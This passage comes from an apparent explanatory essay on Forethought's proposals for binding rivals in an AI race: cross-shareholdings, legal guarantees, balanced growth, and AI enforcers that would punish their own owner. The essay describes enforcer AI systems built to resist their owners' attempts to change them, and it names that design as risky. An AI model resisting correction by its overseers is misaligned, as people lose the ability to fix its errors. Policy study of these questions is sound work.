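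With cross-shareholdings, each company owns part of the other before the race is over. Bob already holds his shares, so he doesn't have to wait for Alice's successors to give him anything. Suppose each owns a quarter of the other, the loser's business is worthless and value is linear in the share. In the earlier example, where a lone racer wins 80 per cent of the time, racing against a slow rival is then worth 0.65σ instead of 0.8σ. Alice slows whenever σ is below about 0.77, up from 0.625.

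Rivals would have to own large stakes in each other. Google owned about 14 per cent of Anthropic in early 2025, without voting rights, and both companies kept racing. Regulators might object to rivals owning so much of each other. The winner could also move its best technology into a new company in which the loser owned nothing. A court could stop this only if the winner still obeyed courts.

A government could guarantee the loser's share by law, or collect it as a tax and pass it on. Either would bind the company no matter who ran it, but a later government could repeal the law. A contract with the state is somewhat firmer. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the Supreme Court held the government liable to savings banks after Congress passed a law that broke federal regulators' promises to them. A later Congress could still break such a promise, but the government would have to pay damages.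 Those damages would do little to deter a government with a decisive advantage, and a foreign rival would have few reasons to count on an American court.

Forethought's proposals are meant for rivals with no court to enforce their agreements. Each side could hand certain decisions to an AI system built to enforce the deal even against its owner. If the owner tried to keep everything, the system would damage the owner's assets until it no longer gained by cheating. The system could also bind new leaders who had never agreed to the deal. The other side would have to inspect the system closely enough to know that it would act, and the owner would have to accept the risk that it might act by mistake. The system would also have to resist the owner's attempts to change it, which would be dangerous if its designers had got something wrong.

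Alternatively, the two sides could jointly build an enforcer with its own military force, run by AI systems that both helped design. In the past, anyone who captured a force that strong would have won everything, but Forethought hopes that AI controllers might be tamper-proof and easy to check. Rivals could also merge some of their functions, as European countries did with trade and currency, until neither could easily manage alone. Forethought is unsure whether a deal between great powers could hold, but is more hopeful than not.

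Balanced growth removes the need to bind a winner because neither side wins. Both sides would expand in step to keep roughly the same balance of power, and each would retaliate if the other grew too fast. Every later leader would then face a rival that could still retaliate, much as parties that alternate in power do. Forethought sets three conditions: each side can observe the other's strength, no single breach can be decisive, and both care enough about the future. To keep any single breach from being decisive, the two sides might have to stay vulnerable to each other on purpose, as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty required.

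They could also agree in stages, for example by first dividing only the resources they expect to use in the next 20 years. The Antarctic Treaty similarly allowed for a review after 30 years, when countries would know more about what the continent was worth. But Gan's result suggests that balanced growth would get harder to police. As both sides added computing power, a secret programme could pull ahead faster, leaving inspectors less time to find each new breach than the one before.
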